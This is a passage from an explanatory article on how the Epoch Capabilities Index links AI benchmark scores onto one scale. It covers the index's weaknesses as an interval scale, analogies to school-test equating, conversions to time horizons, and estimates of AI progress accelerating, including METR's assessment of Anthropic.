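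Removing overlapping benchmarks would be simpler, but it discards information. Lin and Lin tested whether ten selected benchmarks or the full collection better predicted how the same models would rank on held-out benchmarks. In the stricter of two comparisons, using the full collection raised the rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839. The gain was smaller and no longer statistically significant after they removed benchmarks with inconsistent testing conditions. The reweighting itself did not significantly improve prediction. It usefully makes a ranking less sensitive to which benchmarks someone chose to include, but there is little sign that it makes the ranking more accurate.

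### One capability or several?

A single score makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for what a single score leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and looked like general capability. The second, which was only just distinguishable from noise, was high for models that were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's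 Claude models, hence the title, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some fields, which can rank two models in the opposite order from the overall index. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

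One component may explain so much because models have a single underlying ability that improves everything, or because developers work on many unrelated abilities at the same time since customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI sees Claude's uneven profile as weak evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the single scale works only as long as developers keep improving everything together, and a model built with different priorities might not fit on it.

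People certainly don't fit on a single scale with AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single order of difficulty suits both groups. In September 2026, researchers published an extended version of the index with four skills and nine levels of human performance, from average people to committees of experts. The skills are fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering benchmarks. Benchmarks draw on these skills in different proportions.

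The four-skill version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version, with an advantage of about 1,000 ± 33 on the cross-validation measure. Some of that gain may come from the human results, which one dimension was bound to fit badly, so the comparison does not clearly show whether four skills are needed to describe AI models alone.

Estimating the extra skills also requires more data, and the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six per test-taker. Many different combinations of skills explained those scores equally well, and repeated runs produced different ones. The runs agreed on what the four skills were only when the researchers added two assumptions together. The first was that experts are at least as good as less expert people at every skill. The second, which the data could override, was that each new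 release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on agentic capabilities. No leading model had been tested on the older benchmarks that define legacy QA most clearly, so the leading models' scores on that skill come almost entirely from the assumptions.

With so few scores, one dimension is a reasonable compromise for ranking AI models built with broadly similar aims, but it is a poor way to compare them with people.

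### Why a US panel rejected a single scale for school tests

American schools faced a similar problem in the 1990s. States used many different achievement tests, and when President Clinton proposed new national ones, opponents suggested linking the existing tests instead. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether this could work. In the executive summary of *Uncommon Measures* (1999), the council's panel concluded that putting the full range of state and commercial tests on a single scale was "not feasible". The panel also found that linking fewer tests would not necessarily work either, unless they were very similar.

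The panel accepted that a statistician can nearly always calculate a link, but doubted that the linked scores would mean what people took them to mean. Two reading tests can cover different skills, and a student may be good at one set and poor at the other. Tests also differ in format, margin of error, purpose and consequences for the people who take them.

The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter of the same report, reviews earlier attempts. The most successful, the Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s, linked eight reading tests with similar content reasonably accurately. It needed a million-dollar contract and about 200,000 students for the national norms alone. The tests had changed by the time it appeared, so it was already out of date. A later study linked state maths tests to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test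 given to samples of students. The 95% confidence interval for a student's linked score was almost 2 standard deviations wide. Among students with the same state score, predicted NAEP scores also differed by school district and ethnic minority status.

Links can also become less accurate as teaching changes. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP, apparently because teachers had adapted their lessons to the state tests. A link made before then would overestimate later students' NAEP scores.

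AI developers can adapt to benchmarks in much the same way. Ho and colleagues looked for this by estimating capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported and once from benchmarks none of them had. Estimates from the first set were 0.12 units higher on average, about a ninth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences that large. But each set had only about ten benchmarks, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

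The ECI is in some ways more ambitious than the proposal the panel rejected, because it combines coding, maths, vision and general knowledge, while the panel considered only fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade maths. But the panel was concerned with whether a linked score was accurate enough to report for an individual child. The ECI mostly compares models that differ far more than children in the same grade do, and the same model can be run on many benchmarks.

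### Which equating requirements the index meets

The ECI clearly meets only one of the five requirements for equating, which is symmetry. Each benchmark's curve always rises with capability, so converting an expected score from one benchmark to another and back gives the original score.

The benchmarks do not measure the same construct, and they are not equally reliable, which is why the fit gives each its own noise level. Equity fails because a developer whose model is strong at coding would prefer it to be judged on SWE-bench Verified rather than GeoBench. Population invariance also fails, because a link between those two benchmarks based on Claude models would differ from one based on Gemini models, and adding people would change the scale again. Moses's additional requirement, equal conditions of measurement, is not met wherever outside sources tested models with different prompts or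 tools.

Two models with the same ECI are therefore about equally capable across this particular mix of benchmarks, but either could be well ahead on any one of them. ECI is still good enough to compare models that are far apart. Near the middle of the curve, a 2-point lead, like GPT-6 Astra's over Claude Fable 5.1, corresponds to about 4 percentage points on WeirdML, and a different mix of benchmarks could reverse it. A 20-point lead, like GPT-5's over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can mean scoring 69% instead of 31% on WeirdML and 89% instead of 11% on ARC-AGI. Changing a few benchmarks is very unlikely to reverse a lead that large.

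## Can a linked scale measure how fast AI is improving?

An analyst can tell which of two models is ahead from their order on the scale alone. Claiming that progress has doubled in speed requires comparing gaps in different parts of the scale, between different models that mostly took different benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues fitted their trend to frontier models, those that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out. As of late 2025, the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers estimated capabilities without using release dates, so the fit did not force the estimates to rise steadily. When they allowed the trend line one bend, it fit best at April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year.

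Later estimates use the rescaled ECI. Epoch AI first put the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Its newest estimate, from data as of 1 September 2026, separates models by type instead of by date. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have pushed the frontier up by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. The frontier of non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. The two estimates are close for the recent pace but differ for the earlier one, so the speed-up is a little under twofold in the older estimate and about 2.3-fold in the newer one. The older estimate goes back to December 2021, where the data are very uncertain, while the newer one starts with GPT-4 in March 2023.

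Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures of AI capability by how well each predicted models released after the data used to fit it. On three measures (the ECI, an index of maths benchmarks, and a measure based on task length), a pair of straight lines predicted best, with one line for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several continuously steepening curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

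### How quickly could the index reveal a speed-up?

Ho and colleagues also simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. They generated capabilities that rise along a line with one bend and benchmark difficulties that rise along a straight line, then produced benchmark scores from both. The detection method used only these scores. It estimated capabilities from them, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier, and flagged an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

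The method detected a doubling in the pace of improvement within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

In simulations with no change of pace, the method also falsely reported a change 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose an analyst monitors 100 separate periods and the pace doubles in 20 of them. Even if the method detects all 20, it will also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so most alarms will be wrong. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. Their real data gave a ratio of 1.95 in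 2024, just short of the twofold threshold.

The simulation was also an easier case than the real data because its benchmark difficulty rose smoothly, whereas many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, around the time of the apparent bend.

### Does one unit mean the same amount everywhere?

"Twice as fast" makes sense only on an interval scale, where a one-unit difference means the same amount everywhere. Federiakin says in his paper on leaderboards that IRT provides such a scale. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the spacing comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

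Suppose three models come out a year apart and take the same benchmark, which has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. The usual equation, score = σ(C − 2), gives the capabilities C in the third column of the table. Replacing every C with S = 2^C stretches the scale, but each model's predicted score stays the same if the curve becomes σ(log₂S − 2). Replacing C with R = log₂C squeezes the scale, and the curve σ(2^R − 2) also leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

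| Year | Score | Usual scale (C) | Stretched scale (S) | Squeezed scale (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 73% | 3 | 8 | 1.58 |

Progress is steady on the usual scale. On the stretched scale, the second year's gain is twice the first year's, and on the squeezed scale it is 58% of the first year's. An analyst can reshape every other benchmark's curve in the same way, so more scores would not show which scale is right. Changing the origin and unit does not cause this problem, because equal steps remain equal.

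Lewis points out that without an assumption about the shape of the benchmarks' curves, the scores determine only the order of the models. The ECI rules out other scales that would give the same order by assuming that every benchmark has a logistic curve and that the curves differ only in position and steepness. A close fit along the whole scale would be some evidence for the spacing between models, but a clipped straight line fitted Ho and colleagues' data equally well.

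Federiakin's position is strongest for the Rasch model, where all slopes are equal, so one unit of ability adds the same number of logits on every question. Lewis accepts this, but replies that equal steps in the odds of answering questions need not be equal steps in the skill the questions are meant to measure. The ECI lacks even equal steps in the odds, because its slopes differ across benchmarks. One ECI point adds 0.08 logits on WeirdML and 0.21 on ARC-AGI.

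Lewis doesn't think the choice of curve changes the broad picture much. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so the long upward trend looks similar either way. He worries more that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Many benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. Adding them may have tilted the single scale towards these skills and made progress appear to speed up with the new models.

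The newer benchmarks do have steeper slopes, by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The factor rises to about two when Lewis removes a penalty in the fit that shrinks the slopes. WeirdML's steady trend also fits his account, because it comes from a single benchmark. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, and Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's trend may instead be steady because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect.

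### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Tying the scale to something outside the test can give it a meaningful unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this with time horizons. It records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes.

Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion from their capability scale to time horizons in minutes:

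time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This conversion gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, and it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The time horizon doubles when 3.69 times the gain in C equals the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693), so a doubling requires a gain of 0.188 units. At 0.55 units a year, that takes 0.34 years, or about 4.1 months. Ho and colleagues give about 5 months in their main text and about 4 in a footnote. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, its rule of thumb was 5 points per doubling, which gives 4.3 months at the current 14 points a year.

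So steady progress on one chart appears as exponential growth on the other. Minutes measure time, but equal increases in minutes need not be equal increases in capability. Lewis gives the example of two successive Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which have time horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, this update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

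Most people therefore plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether that is justified, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' successes and failures, and let the relation between difficulty and human time follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

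Difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures, though some of the differences may be due to chance.

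Nguyen and Fithian conclude that an outside quantity makes ability easier to interpret only if it predicts which tasks are hard, and that equal steps in it are comparable only if its relation to difficulty keeps the same shape. METR's tasks take humans up to about 30 hours. The relation may not hold for longer tasks, so extending Ho and colleagues' formula far beyond that range is a guess.

The tasks also have to resemble the work people care about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, so the two kinds of figure measure different things, and someone who uses a converted ECI score to decide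 how long a job to give a model could be badly misled.

Time horizons are not fully independent evidence of the 2024 acceleration either. METR's test joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and the trend bends around when models had mastered the short set. Lewis suspects that the longer tasks separate models more sharply. If so, the time horizon and the ECI could show the same bend because both switched to tests that separate models more sharply at about the same time.

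### Why matching rankings do not confirm a rate

Researchers often check a capability scale by showing that it ranks models in much the same order as another scale. This is weak evidence that the scale measures the rate of progress correctly. All three scales in the table above rank the models identically, but one shows steady progress, one shows acceleration and one shows a slowdown.

The same problem arises with real data in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which estimates how fast the price of using AI models has fallen. New models tend to cost about as much as the ones they surpass, so tracking each model's own price misses most of the improvement. Zhu instead estimated how price varies with capability, then measured how much the price of a given capability level fell between January 2025 and July 2026.

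The capability scale came from 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. Ten benchmarks with scores from both before and after July 2024 served as anchors between the two periods. Zhu linked the rest of the scale to these anchors by fixed parameter calibration, treating each benchmark as a single test item.

Six of the nine anchors Zhu could test showed differential functioning between models released in different years. Leaked questions could cause this, but so could other differences between models from different years. When Zhu refitted the scale without those six anchors, the old and new capability estimates for 496 models had a rank correlation of 0.998.

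The fall in prices changed much more. The table gives the annual fall in price per token (the unit of text that AI companies charge for) at constant capability. Each row shows the result of a different way of handling uncertainty in the capability estimates.

| How Zhu treated the capability estimates | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Drew several plausible values for each model | 40% | 29% |
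| Pulled noisy estimates towards the average for models of the same period | 53% | 30% |
| Took the estimates as exact | 59% | 32% |

Under the second and third treatments, the slowdown was too large to be explained by sampling error. Under the first, which Zhu had chosen in advance, it was smaller and could have been due to chance. The price index slowed because removing the anchors changed the distances between models, which changed the estimated price of an extra unit of capability. That price premium roughly halved when Zhu assumed the estimates were exact.

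The result shows that a rate calculated from the scale can change substantially even when the rank correlation is nearly perfect. It does not show that AI itself was improving more slowly than it seemed, because the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten anchors and by 1.55 with six of them removed.

In 1986, reading results from NAEP, an American school assessment, suggested that 9- and 17-year-olds had become much worse readers in two years. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick investigated the decline in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). The 1986 assessment had reused reading questions from 1984 but changed their order, the timing and the other material in the booklets. To measure the effect of these changes, the testing programme gave the old and new versions to randomly equivalent groups of students in 1988. The changes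 explained much of the apparent decline.

A shared question can thus change in difficulty even if its wording stays the same. For AI models, a new prompt, a new set of tools or a larger computing budget could cause such a change, and these often differ from one generation of models to the next. In Zhu's data, developers had reported 40% of the scores on the ten anchors, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks. To repeat the 1988 experiment with AI, researchers would run the same models under both the old and the new conditions.

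### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI to judge whether its models are improving faster than before. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the company's system card (its report on a model's abilities and risks), describes the method. Anthropic fits two joined straight lines to scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Because Anthropic uses mostly internal benchmarks, its scores are on a different scale from Epoch AI's. The ratio of slopes is easier to compare because it does not depend on either index's origin or unit, though it still depends on the choice of benchmarks and the spacing of the scale.

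METR used this index, known as the AECI, for the main measurement in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

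Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also drew on interviews and internal data about computing, staffing and AI use to reach its overall conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

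METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that the main cause may instead be that Anthropic adopted large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did. In the public ECI, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, so the whole frontier did not speed up twice.

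Either cause could produce the same bend in Anthropic's scores, so deciding between them takes other evidence. Outsiders can't examine much of that evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.
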